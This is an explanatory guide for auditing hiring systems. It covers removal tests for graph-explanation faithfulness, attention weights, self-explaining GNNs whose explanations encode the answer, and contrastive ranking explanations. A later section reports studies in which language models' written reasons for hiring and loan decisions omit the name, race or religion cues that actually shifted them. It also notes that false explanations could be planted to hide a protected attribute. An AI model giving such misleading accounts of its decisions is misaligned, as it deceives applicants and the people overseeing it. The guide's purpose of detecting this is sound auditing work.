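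Kubo and colleagues measured how serious this can be in models that fill in missing facts in a knowledge graph, a task similar to predicting a link between an applicant and a vacancy. They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 for ranking the right answer first, ½ for second and ⅓ for third, and takes the average. They removed links at random and compared the original model with an evaluator, a second model trained on graphs with some links missing.

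| Links removed | NELL-995: original | NELL-995: evaluator | FB15k-237: original | FB15k-237: evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.462 | 0.472 | 0.422 | 0.427 |
| 10% | 0.130 | 0.455 | 0.402 | 0.412 |
| 50% | 0.057 | 0.364 | 0.310 | 0.342 |

On NELL-995, removing 10% of the links ruined the original model's performance but hardly affected the evaluator's, so the remaining links must still have held most of the useful information. On FB15k-237, the removal hurt the original model only slightly more than the evaluator. An auditor can't tell in advance which result a hiring system will resemble, but can find out by removing 10% of its links at random and checking how much worse the ranking gets.

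The simplest of several proposed remedies is to remove less at a time. *Towards Robust Fidelity* proposes measures based on random partial removal, which keeps the cut graph closer to the original. For example, the auditor could delete each shown path with a probability of 0.5, recalculate the score, repeat this many times and average the drops. Ana's average drop would be 0.275, half of the full 0.55. If Carla's screen showed both her paths, both would be deleted in a quarter of the runs, and her average drop would be 0.20. The method therefore also detects interchangeable paths. However, smaller effects take more runs to measure.

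*GInX-Eval* instead retrains the model on the cut graphs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and the retrained model isn't the one that scored Ana. This method can therefore show that a path contains useful information, but not that the original model used it.

Kubo and colleagues keep the original model and add an evaluator for use during the search for an explanation. They argue that the relevant evidence is usually near the person or thing in question, so their preferred evaluator learns from graphs that lose more of their distant links:

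chance of dropping a link = base rate × distance, up to a maximum

On FB15k-237, the researchers gave a link one step away a 5% chance of being removed and a link four or more steps away a 20% chance. On WN18RR, a graph of word meanings, they kept only the part within four steps of the starting point. The distance-based evaluator scored 0.479, compared with 0.369 for one that lost links at the same rate at every distance.

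The explanations themselves improved much less. With 50 links per explanation on WN18RR, RAW-Explainer scored 0.489 using this evaluator and 0.479 using the original model. A random walk with the same settings scored 0.483 without learning which links matter. The evaluator seems more useful for judging cut graphs than for finding better explanations.

RAW-Explainer's experiments also call for caution because their main test checks whether the kept links lead the model to the *true* answer. In hiring, that would be like checking whether the links point to the person who eventually got the job. An auditor needs to know whether they reproduce the model's score, even when that score is wrong. The smallest explanations in the experiments also had 25 links, far more than a recruiter would see. An auditor who uses an evaluator should first confirm that it reproduces the original scores on uncut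 graphs.

Without any of these remedies, the auditor can still compare explanations tested with the same kind of removal. Because of the same problem, *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) uses its fidelity scores only for such comparisons.

### The dispute over attention

Many systems choose the displayed path by its attention weights, and researchers have argued since 2019 about whether such weights explain anything. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied models that process text and found that attention weights often did not correlate with other measures of a word's importance. It also found that very different sets of weights gave practically the same predictions, and concluded that standard attention doesn't provide meaningful explanations.

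Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the poor correlation but objected to the experiment with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, although in a real model a trained component computes them. A typical film review in the data had 179 words, so it is no surprise that many weightings lead to the same yes-or-no answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, and that attention offers "an explanation" rather than "the explanation".

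They proposed four tests, which an auditor could adapt:

1. **Make all the weights equal.** If the model works just as well, attention wasn't doing much. For sorting news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, barely moved, from 0.964 to 0.960. For detecting diabetes in hospital notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
2. **Retrain the model from different random starting points.** This shows how much the weights vary anyway. They stayed similar for short film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes.
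3. **Give the weights to a simpler model** that looks at each word separately. On the diabetes task, it scored 0.753 with the original weights and 0.404 with equal ones, so the weights did contain useful information.
4. **Train a whole second model** to make the same predictions with different weights. This was possible, but on three of the four tasks the new weights were much less useful to the simpler model.

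Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that the fourth test's success should worry anyone looking for a single true explanation. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Attention weights can carry information about what matters, but a high weight on an input doesn't prove that the input changed the result.

Later work on graphs hasn't settled the question, which *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) still describes as contested. In *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026), removing the neighbour with the highest learned weight reduced the predicted probability 12.2 times as much as removing a random neighbour on one dataset, but the effect was weaker on another. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) suggests that part of the problem is how people read the weights. Information from one link can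 reach a node by several routes through the model's layers, so the paper combines the weights along all of them.

The closest evidence to hiring comes from Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is Not the Only Choice*, who tested a recommender that uses paths as part of its input. They trained it ten times, and only 16% of the sampled paths had stable attention weights. When they added an irrelevant path, the weights did not single it out. They also fed the model only the paths with the highest attention weights and measured the average squared difference from the original score, where lower is better:

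| Dataset | Random paths | Highest attention | Selected by effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 0.998 | 0.661 | 0.261 |
| Car products | 0.630 | 0.656 | 0.001 |
| Toys and games | 0.337 | 0.263 | 0.004 |
| Films | 0.492 | 0.045 | 0.0007 |

Attention did better than random selection on three datasets and slightly worse on the fourth. The last column shows the better of Li and colleagues' own two methods, which look for paths where a small change lowers the score. This test favors such methods, and the one shown also kept more paths on three of the datasets, but its lead is large.

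The unstable weights do not by themselves show that the weights are unfaithful, because ten training runs produce ten different models, and each set of weights could be faithful to its own model. For an auditor, the instability is mainly a reason to repeat the tests whenever the provider retrains the system.

High attention weights are therefore a reasonable way to choose paths for the removal tests, but they can't replace the tests. The same applies to the explanations that self-explaining models produce as part of computing a prediction. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) masked the patterns that two such models weighted most heavily, and the predictions hardly changed.

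### A test protocol

The protocol below assumes that the auditor can run the stored model and graph. A clear failure is strong evidence against a provider's claim that the path explains the score, but passing doesn't prove the claim, because some explanations can pass these tests without explaining the score.

1. **Write down the rules before testing.** They should state which number the auditor will measure, whether to delete links or silence them, and what counts as a pass. Di Mauro and colleagues found that some conclusions changed when they measured a probability instead of the model's raw output, so choosing afterwards would make it easy to get the desired result.

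2. **Measure the noise.** Score each unchanged application five times. If Ana's score varies between 0.88 and 0.92, a drop of 0.03 means very little.

3. **Sample applicants, not paths.** One applicant's paths share links, so ten paths from Ana tell the auditor less than one path from each of ten people. The sample should include rejected applicants and people close to the threshold. If about half the explanations pass, a random sample of 100 applicants gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and 400 reduces it to about 5. Ana's employer had only 100 applicants, so the auditor can test them all.

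4. **Run both tests on every applicant in the sample.** Record the scores and whether the decision changed. For a neural network, repeat the tests with random partial removal. If the two versions disagree, the unfamiliar graph may be to blame.

5. **Compare the shown paths with random ones.** The random paths should be equal in number and length, and should also connect the applicant to the vacancy. Loose links make too easy an opponent: in Kubo and colleagues' experiments, links picked at random from the whole graph were almost useless, while random walks from the starting point did well. With 19 random sets, the shown set would come first by luck only once in 20 times. Ana has just three possible pairs of paths, and removing the pair on her screen costs 0.55, compared with 0.60 and 0.65 for the others. The system showed the recruiter the pair that mattered least.

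6. **Generate the explanation again.** Di Mauro and colleagues restarted GNNExplainer, a widely used explanation method, five times on each graph and often got rankings of the links that had little in common. If Ana's path changes between restarts, the auditor should test each version and report how often each appeared.

7. **Report the failures and everything left out.** This includes applicants for whom the system found no path, runs that crashed, and any rule that changed after testing began. Suppose 10 of the 100 applicants have no path and 80 of the other 90 explanations pass. The provider might advertise a pass rate of 89%, but the system gave only 80 of the 100 applicants an explanation that passed.

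## Look for explanations that pass the tests but do not explain

Self-explaining graph neural networks provide the clearest cases of explanations that pass the removal tests without explaining the score. People tend to trust these models more than post-hoc methods because the explanation is part of the calculation.

### An explanation that only encodes the answer

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies models with two parts. The first part, the extractor, reads the whole graph and gives each node a relevance score between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring nodes become the explanation. The second part, the classifier, makes its prediction from the explanation alone. The explanation can still be unfaithful, because the extractor has read the whole graph and its choice of nodes can work as a code for the answer.

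Their example is an artificial dataset called RBGV. Each graph has up to 100 red and blue nodes, plus exactly one green node and one violet node. The right answer is "positive" if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and "negative" otherwise. The green and violet nodes carry no information, because every graph has one of each. Yet a model with these two rules is always right:

- The extractor shows the violet node if blue nodes outnumber red ones, and the green node if they don't.
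- The classifier answers "positive" for violet and "negative" for green.

The extractor does all the counting, but a reader of the explanations would conclude that violet nodes make a graph positive. If the designers swapped the two colours in both rules, the model would be just as accurate, but its explanations would be the opposite.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that this can happen in five published designs (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN). If every graph contains the same few nodes, one for each possible answer, and the extractor marks each node as either relevant or not, then each design can predict perfectly and do as well as possible on its own training objective while marking only those uninformative nodes as relevant.

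The training objective of SMGNN shows why. It is roughly:

loss = prediction errors + λ × (sum of relevance scores ÷ number of nodes) + a penalty for scores between 0 and 1

Training reduces the loss, and λ sets how strongly the loss favours short explanations. In a graph with 60 blue nodes, 40 red ones, one green and one violet, showing only the violet node adds λ × 1/102 to the loss, while showing all the nodes that decide the answer adds λ × 100/102. Neither version makes any errors, so training favours the false explanation, the violet node. A second theorem shows that for larger patterns, including ones that don't appear in every graph, a false explanation does at least as well in training as the true one, provided it is no larger.

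The theorems show that such models exist, not that training will always produce them. They also don't cover every system that displays a path. JobMatchAI's weighted sum has no extractor, and OKRA's score uses information from outside the displayed links.

### The red and blue nodes in hiring terms

This illustration is invented and doesn't describe any real product. The bookkeeping path and the earlier-job path, which all 100 applicants have, can play the part of the green and violet nodes. Suppose the provider replaces Ana's recommender with a two-part model:

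- If the applicant shares a postcode with the past hire, the first part shows the bookkeeping path. If not, it shows the earlier-job path.
- The second part gives a score of 0.90 for the bookkeeping path, 0.55 for the earlier-job path, and 0 if it receives neither.

Ana still gets 0.90 and Ben 0.55, and the postcode alone decides both scores. Ana's screen shows a path that is true and relevant to the job. The removal tests give these results:

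| What stays in the applicant's record | Ana (bookkeeping shown) | Ben (earlier job shown) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Everything except the shown path | 0 | 0 |
| Only the shown path | 0 | 0.55 |

Ana's path passes the necessity test with the largest possible drop, because the second part depends on the path as a signal. It fails the sufficiency test because, without the postcode, the first part looks for the earlier-job path, which the auditor has removed. Ben's path passes both tests perfectly, even though the missing postcode link caused his low score.

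The same thing happens in RBGV. A green node on its own still gives "negative", since zero blue nodes don't outnumber zero red ones. Removing the green node leaves the classification undecided. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that necessity tests are unsuitable for finding this kind of failure.

A careful recruiter might notice that a related job is an odd reason to reject Ben. But many interfaces show reasons only for recommended candidates, and with those, nobody would see the reason for Ben's rejection.

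### How often the tests reject false explanations

To find out how well existing tests work, Azzolin and colleagues applied them to models whose explanations they knew to be false. Besides RBGV, they used three datasets:

- **MNISTsp** contains images of handwritten digits, turned into graphs. The false explanations pointed to background pixels.
- **MUTAG** contains molecules that the model sorts by whether they cause mutations. The false explanations pointed to carbon or hydrogen atoms, which are common in both groups.
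- **SST2P** contains short comments about films, which the model sorts into positive and negative. The false explanations pointed to a comma or a full stop.

Each test used up to 50 altered versions of a graph. A sufficiency test rejected the explanation if any version changed the prediction, and a necessity test rejected it if any version left the prediction the same. A perfect test would reject 100%. The ranges below cover three models.

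| Test | RBGV | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation (Fid−) | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Remove the explanation (Fid+) | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Cut random links outside it (RFid−) | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Replace the rest with part of another graph (Suf) | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| EST | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

The third test did badly on RBGV and SST2P because it cuts links but leaves every node in place, and in RBGV the answer depends only on which nodes are present. A hiring audit that cuts only links could have the same gap, because the applicant's free-text description stays in the record and can still affect the score.

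Despite its 99% result, Suf also rejects good explanations. When Azzolin and colleagues ran the tests on explanations that contained everything relevant to the answer, Suf wrongly rejected 35% to 93% of them, while EST wrongly rejected 1% to 7%.

EST stands for Extension Sufficiency Test, and Azzolin and colleagues designed it for this problem. It keeps the explanation and tries many different combinations of everything else:

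EST = the largest change in the prediction, over all graphs that contain the explanation and lie within the original graph

A large graph has too many combinations to try them all, so the procedure takes a random sample:

1. Keep every node and link in the explanation.
2. Drop each of the other nodes with a probability of one half.
3. Drop each of the other remaining links with a probability of one half.
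4. Run the model on what is left and record how much the prediction changed.
5. Repeat, for example 50 times, and report the largest change.

Most other tests report an average, which can hide one revealing result among many uninformative ones. In the illustration, Ana has only two paths besides bookkeeping, so the auditor can try all four combinations. Keeping the earlier job but not the postcode gives 0.55, and keeping neither gives 0. The largest change is 0.90, so her explanation fails EST.

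Even so, EST missed about half of the false explanations on RBGV and almost as many on SST2P. The misses on RBGV are probably due to random sampling. If a graph has 80 blue nodes and 20 red ones, dropping about half of each leaves roughly 40 and 10, and the answer stays the same. For one model, EST's rejection rate rose to about 65% with more attempts. The other tests either didn't improve or levelled off at about 17%.

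EST can also reject a faithful explanation because the cut graph looks unlike anything in the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider false alarms less harmful than deceiving users. EST can't detect padding either. An explanation that includes the applicant's entire record always passes, because there is nothing left to remove.

By definition, EST only removes things, but many hiring rejections depend on something the applicant doesn't have. Ben's only other path is bookkeeping, and he scores 0.55 with or without it, so his EST is 0 and his false explanation passes. The auditor can show that the explanation is false only by adding the postcode link to his record.

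### False explanations that nobody planned

Azzolin and colleagues also trained models in the ordinary way, with settings that favoured short explanations but without trying to make them false. The last column below describes the training runs they examined in detail.

| Data and model | Correct answers | Rejected by EST | What the explanations showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV, SMGNN | 99% | 87% | Green and violet nodes, or nothing at all |
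| RBGV, DIR | 98% | 70% | The violet node, or a single blue one |
| MNISTsp, SMGNN | 87% | over 99% | Background pixels |
| MNISTsp, GSAT | 95% | 2% | The digit and some background |
| SST2P, DIR | 83% | 50% | Punctuation and filler words |
| SST2P, SMGNN | 83% | 4% | Words that express an opinion |

SMGNN gave sensible explanations for film comments and useless ones for digits, so an auditor learns little from the name of the design. DIR, which is not one of the five designs in the theorem, shows a fixed share of the nodes. When the researchers cut that share from 50% to 1% on RBGV, accuracy barely changed, even though a handful of nodes are not enough to determine which colour is in the majority.

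A hiring interface with room for only one or two paths could create similar pressure if the provider trains the model to keep its explanations that short. An auditor should ask how strongly the training rewards brevity and what the explanations look like when that reward is weaker. Azzolin and colleagues warn that someone could also plant such explanations deliberately to hide a model's use of a protected attribute.

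### Comparing explanations with random ones and with themselves

An earlier study, *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023), had already raised doubts about self-explaining models. It compared the explanations of four such models with random pieces of the same size from the same graphs. It used two sets of molecules and two artificial datasets, and left out two of the 16 combinations of model and dataset because the model's predictions were too poor. In the remaining 14, the random pieces did at least as well as the model's explanation three times on the sufficiency test and seven times on the necessity test.

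In one case, a model got every answer right, but removing its explanations changed only 1% of its predictions, while removing a random piece changed 50%. In another, a model's explanations had a perfect unfaithfulness score of 0.00, but so did random explanations. Without that comparison, a provider could have advertised the score as proof of faithfulness.

Christiansen and colleagues suggest one possible cause. Some of these models compare a graph with typical examples learned in training. The explanation may be faithful to that comparison, but the software can then only translate it inexactly into particular nodes and links.

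Another check is to run the model on its own explanation. If the explanation contains the evidence the model relied on, the model should pick out the same links again. Picking different ones is called self-inconsistency, and all the main types of self-explaining graph network show it to some extent. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, trace the problem to the way these networks compute relevance. A link's relevance score depends on the representations of the nodes at its ends, which depend on those nodes' neighbours. The first explanation gives less weight to some neighbours, which changes the scores of nearby links in the second run.

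On an artificial dataset where a small pattern determines the answer, the links in that pattern mostly kept their scores, and most changes were among irrelevant links. Tai and colleagues propose that the model has learned a fixed signal for some links, while others get high scores only because of their surroundings. When the pressure for brevity was at its strongest setting, accuracy fell from over 95% to 81%, and even the important links became unstable.

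They use the instability to correct the explanation:

new relevance = first relevance × (1 − η × change between the two runs), but never below 0

The designer chooses η. With η = 1, a link that falls from 0.8 to 0.3 gets 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, while one that stays at 0.7 keeps that value and moves ahead of it. The correction adds only about 4–6% to computing time. If a hiring provider uses such a correction, the auditor should test the corrected explanation, since the recruiter sees that one.

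An explanation can be consistent and still be false, though inconsistency is a reason for suspicion. If the auditor runs the invented two-part model on Ben's explanation alone, the result shows the earlier job again and no postcode link.

None of these graph experiments used hiring data. They show that accurate models can have worthless explanations and that common tests miss many of these explanations, but they don't show how often this happens in recruitment software.

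### Language models that write their own reasons

In some systems a language model reads the CV and the vacancy, rates the applicant and writes an explanation of the rating. Unlike the language model in JobMatchAI, which has no part in the scoring, such a model could base its rating on one thing and cite another in its explanation.

Researchers check for this by changing a single detail, such as the applicant's name, and reading the reasons whenever the decision changes. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with real IT CVs. They told the models not to discriminate and added realistic details, such as a description of the company. In some set-ups, changing only the names and pronouns moved interview rates by up to 12 percentage points. They searched the written reasons from three commercial models, using keywords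 and a second language model, and found no mention of race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then examined the 63 CVs for which the decision of Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason before answering, had flipped. Again, none of the reasons it gave mentioned race or gender. If 5% of such explanations mentioned either, the chance of finding none in 63 would be about 4%.

Taking names off the CVs wouldn't necessarily solve this. In another experiment, the CVs had no names but listed membership of a college's alumni network, and changing the college alone shifted decisions. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal prestige and region as well as race.

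A larger study looked for influences that nobody had listed in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on 1,336 pairings of a CV with a job description:

1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests features that might affect a decision.
2. For each feature, it writes two versions of an application, one with more of the feature and one with less.
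3. The model under test decides whether to interview each version and gives its reasons.
4. The researchers count how often the decision flips in each direction and test whether the imbalance could be chance.
5. They look at the reasons in the flipped cases. If no more than 30% cite the feature, they call it an "unverbalized bias".

All seven models had at least one such influence in hiring, typically worth 3 to 5 percentage points. One model favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. The percentages understate how many people a feature can affect. Suppose a feature flips 100 decisions one way and 50 the other. The net difference is 50 out of 1,336, or 3.7 points, but 150 decisions changed, some of them perhaps at random.

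In a loan example from the same study, two versions of an application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, giving its debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

The written reasons did cover some influences, such as how near the applicant lived and whether they had international experience. One race-related feature appeared in an unusually high share of Grok 4.1 Fast's answers, 67.5% compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But mentioning a feature doesn't show that the model used it. In loan applications, Grok's answers often mentioned a person's background only to dismiss it as irrelevant.

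The method has limits that matter for an audit. It can find only the features that the first language model generates. In a test, it found 34 of 40 hidden biases that the researchers had added on purpose. The hiring test covered only software engineering. Arcuschin and colleagues also use "bias" for any systematic shift, including one caused by legitimate criteria missing from the model's explanation.

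Other studies show that results depend on the model and the job. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found no overall effect of names on scores, but one model gave the same senior legal CV 78 under one name and 55 under another. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), telling the model to ignore the name failed with all five models, while deleting the name removed nearly the whole effect. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) applies the name-changing method to CV summaries written by a language model. An auditor should do the same if recruiters read the summary instead of the CV.

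### Evidence that written reasons are informative

These results don't make the written reasons worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. A model first answers a question about one record, such as whether an employee will soon leave the company, and explains its answer. Other models then predict its answer for a similar real record that differs in one or two features. They predict once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

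NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the NSG is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 30%, meaning the explanation removed 30% of the errors. For the 18 models in the study, the NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, based on 7,000 pairs of records.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predicting models answered wrong after reading them. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model and between 6% and 9% for the leading ones. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had a car drive straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

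Part of the benefit does not depend on self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The NSG fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by between 1.7 and 3 points for the other families. The researchers take this drop as evidence that models have information about their own decisions that other models lack. That seems right, but another model's plausible guess was nearly as useful.

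The finding is also compatible with the hiring experiments. Suppose a model decides mostly on experience and skills, but the name changes 4% of its decisions. An explanation that mentions only experience and skills would help a reader predict most of the other 96%. It would have a fairly high NSG but omit the influence an auditor most needs to know about. Mayne and colleagues describe NSG as an average that may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. Their data included employee turnover and income but no hiring decisions. The NSG varied from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

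### What an auditor may infer from written reasons

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating a model's reasons as arguments for a person to evaluate, not as a record of how the model decided. This works well when a recruiter is assessing a candidate. If the stated reason is that Ana has done bookkeeping, the recruiter can check her CV and decide whether it matters, however the system produced the score. It doesn't work if Ben asks under the GDPR how the system used his data, because an argument for rejecting him isn't an account of what the system did.

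| In the written reasons | What the auditor may infer | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the applicant | The fact may be true | Check the CV |
| A factor, such as location | It may have affected the score | Change it and score again |
| No mention of a factor | Nothing about whether it mattered | Change it and score again |
| Opposite judgements of the same fact in two versions | The detail that differs may be the real cause | Repeat both versions to rule out chance |
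| A statement that the model ignored the name | Nothing | Change the name and score again |

Testing by changing details is harder with a language model than with Ana's three paths. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that even removing a comma can change a decision. A model may also give the same answer after the auditor deletes the relevant words, because it fills the gap from general knowledge. The auditor should therefore test a change that should not matter, such as an extra space, as well as repeating each version to measure the noise. If the extra space moves Ana's score by as much as a new postcode does, the auditor cannot attribute the change in score to the postcode.

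Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. Karvonen and Marks found differences of 6 to 9 points between racial groups when three models answered only yes or no. The differences disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, and came back when the instructions said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The auditor should therefore use the employer's exact instructions, with written reasons switched on if recruiters normally see them. Recording the scores also helps, because *Can AI Judge You?* found that yes-or-no decisions often stayed the same when an applicant's relevant qualifications changed.

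## Compare the chosen applicant with those ranked below

Removing paths from Ana's record shows what produced her score, but not why she was preferred over the other applicants. An employer with one payroll job and 100 applicants has to choose between them, and Ben will want to know what Ana had that he lacked.

The two paths on Ana's screen don't show why he was ranked below the chosen applicant, because he has both. The two applicants differ only in the postcode path, which the screen leaves out.

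An answer to "why this applicant rather than that one?" is a contrastive explanation. In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) point out that such a question also contains the question "why not the other way around?" To answer this second question, an auditor has to find the smallest change that would reverse the order.

### A reason for the score may not be a reason for the rank

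*Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (2018) distinguishes between pointwise explanations, which consider one item's score, and listwise explanations, which consider the whole ranking. In a pointwise explanation, bookkeeping accounts for a third of Ana's score (0.30 of 0.90). It contributes nothing to a listwise explanation, because all 100 applicants get the same 0.30 and the order would be the same without it.

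The features that matter most in a ranking also depend on who applies. *RankingSHAP* (2024) tests explanation methods on a candidate-ranking model whose rules include exceptions for certain universities. The job requirements matter most in a list where no exception applies, but the university matters more than usual in a list where the model is biased against one candidate. Only RankingSHAP's own method detects this increase.

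### How to compare two applicants

The following procedure requires the stored graph and a model the auditor can run:

1. **Choose the comparisons.** For each shortlisted applicant, take the five rejected applicants with the highest scores. Add the rejected applicant whose record is most similar, since similar records leave fewer differences to examine.
2. **List every path from each applicant to the vacancy**, including those the screen leaves out.
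3. **Mark the differences.** These are paths that only one applicant has, and shared paths that contribute different amounts. In a graph neural network, the same skill can be worth less to someone with a longer CV because the model averages it with more neighbours.
4. **Swap the differences between the two records**, one at a time and then in pairs, and recalculate both scores. Ten differences give 10 single swaps and 45 pairs.
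5. **Record every swap of the smallest size that reverses the order**, and check whether the recruiter's screen showed any of the paths involved.

For Ana and Ben there is only one swap to try. Giving Ben the postcode link and taking it from Ana exchanges their scores.

Changing only Ana's record would give a misleading answer. Without the postcode path she ties with Ben at 0.55, so a program that insists on a reversal has to remove two paths, and any two will do. Removing bookkeeping and the earlier job leaves her with 0.35. The program could then report the two displayed paths as the reason she ranks above Ben, even though he has both. Removing the same path from both applicants avoids this mistake:

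| Removed from both records | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Bookkeeping | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Earlier job | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Bookkeeping and earlier job | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Postcode | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

An auditor should compare the chosen applicant with several others before drawing conclusions about the system, because a change that puts Ana below Ben may leave her above everyone else. *Faithfully Explaining Rankings* rejects pairwise explanations for this reason. That seems too strict for hiring, where a rejected applicant may reasonably ask about one rival.

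### What a selection of paths leaves out

Most screens have room for only a few paths. To find out how much is missing, the auditor can calculate what percentage of the chosen applicant's score the displayed paths account for, and what percentage of her lead over a lower-ranked applicant. The paths on Ana's screen account for 61% of her score (0.55 of 0.90) but none of her 0.35 lead over Ben. A provider that reported only the 61% would make the explanation look much more useful than it is.

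The selection rule may also favour variety over strength. PURE, the system that Wang and Liu built to avoid reasons that don't fit the reader, gives its language model five paths per recommendation. It first scores each path for relevance to the user, then picks them one by one using this formula:

value of a path = 0.6 × its relevance − 0.4 × its similarity to the closest path already chosen

Suppose an applicant's bookkeeping certificate has a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 to a bookkeeping path already on the list. Its value is 0.54 − 0.32 = 0.22. A language course with a relevance of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.1 has a value of 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26, so the system shows the course. The explanation is more varied as a result, but a recruiter could easily mistake the five paths for the five strongest reasons.

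When PURE selected paths to explain book recommendations, 16.8% of the features in its explanations had no support in the reader's known preferences, compared with 38.5% when the system used all the retrieved facts. But Wang and Liu didn't test whether the five selected paths account for an item's rank.

### Paths through very common nodes

A hub is a node with unusually many links. In a hiring graph it might be a large employer, a capital city or a generic skill such as "communication". Hubs lie on short paths between almost any two nodes, so a search for short paths keeps returning paths through them. As a result, applicants with quite different careers get the same explanation.

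PAGSL, the academic recommender from Xu and colleagues, has a hub penalty meant to prevent this. In one of their examples, many of the paths between two researchers ran through highly connected scholars and broad fields such as "Statistics". PAGSL dropped these and kept paths through "Internet of Things" and "Automation", which are more informative about what the two have in common.

They measure the problem in two ways, both based on a path's intermediate nodes, meaning those between its two ends:

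- **Average node degree** is the number of links that the intermediate nodes have, averaged within each path and then over all the paths.
- **Hub inclusion ratio** is the share of paths with at least one intermediate node among the 1% of nodes with the most links.

The table compares PAGSL with an ordinary shortest-path search and with a version that uses PAGSL's learned link weights but no hub penalty. Each cell gives the average node degree, then the hub inclusion ratio.

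| Dataset | Shortest path | Learned weights, no hub penalty | PAGSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholat | 159, 75% | 102, 31% | 74, 10% |
| AMiner | 99, 79% | 54, 46% | 28, 16% |
| ResearchGate | 76, 65% | 48, 39% | 38, 19% |

The penalty works, but these figures show only that the displayed paths avoid hubs. When Xu and colleagues removed the displayed paths from the graph, the model's score fell by an average of 0.018 on Scholat, 0.075 on AMiner and 0.083 on ResearchGate. A small drop may only mean that another path was enough, as with Carla's certificate. The paper doesn't give the drop for paths chosen without the penalty, so readers can't tell whether avoiding hubs made the explanations less faithful.

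Xu and colleagues expect the method to transfer to other fields with little change, though they tested it only on academic networks. Both measures should carry over to hiring, since an auditor needs only the graph and the displayed paths to calculate them. The penalty is riskier because it could hide a bias the auditor is looking for. A famous company is a hub, so if a model favours people who once worked there, the penalty would steer the explanation away from that link. The auditor should therefore keep hub paths in the list for testing, even if the recruiter never sees them.

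For a shortlist, it is also more useful to count how many of the vacancy's applicants have a path than to count a node's links in the whole graph. Few people in a national database have payroll experience, but nearly everyone who applies for a payroll job does. Here, all 100 applicants have the bookkeeping path. Bookkeeping is still a sensible requirement, and an explanation could list it as one that every applicant met, separately from the reasons that decided between them.

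Wang and Liu add that a node with many links can be either informative or generic, so PURE also checks how widely its neighbours are spread over different topics. A large hospital and the skill "teamwork" might both have 5,000 links, but the hospital would count as more specific because most of its links lead to health workers, while those of "teamwork" lead to workers in many fields. When the researchers switched off all of PURE's checks for generic nodes, the share of unsupported features on the book data rose from 16.8% to 26.3%.

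### Programs that search for the smallest change

Each applicant has hundreds of links, so a program has to do the searching. *Explaining Expert Search and Team Formation Systems with ExES* (Golzadeh, Golab and Szlichta, 2024) describes the closest published case to hiring. Its tool explains systems that search a network of people for experts on a topic. The tool adds or removes skills and collaborations until a person enters or leaves the top ten.

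In a search for "database management quality", the researcher Divesh Srivastava ranked 11th. Adding the skill "analytics" to his record moved him up to fifth. Adding "repository" to the record of his collaborator Bei Yu also moved Srivastava into the top ten. He can't do much about a colleague's record, but an auditor would want to know that it affects his rank. Ben can't do much about his missing path either, because it depends on where a past hire lives.

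The tool doesn't always find the smallest change because, to save time, it tries only the ten skills most similar to the search terms. When Golzadeh and colleagues compared it with a search through every skill, only 43% of the skill additions it suggested for researchers were as small as possible. A provider that claims to report "the smallest change" should say which changes its program tried.

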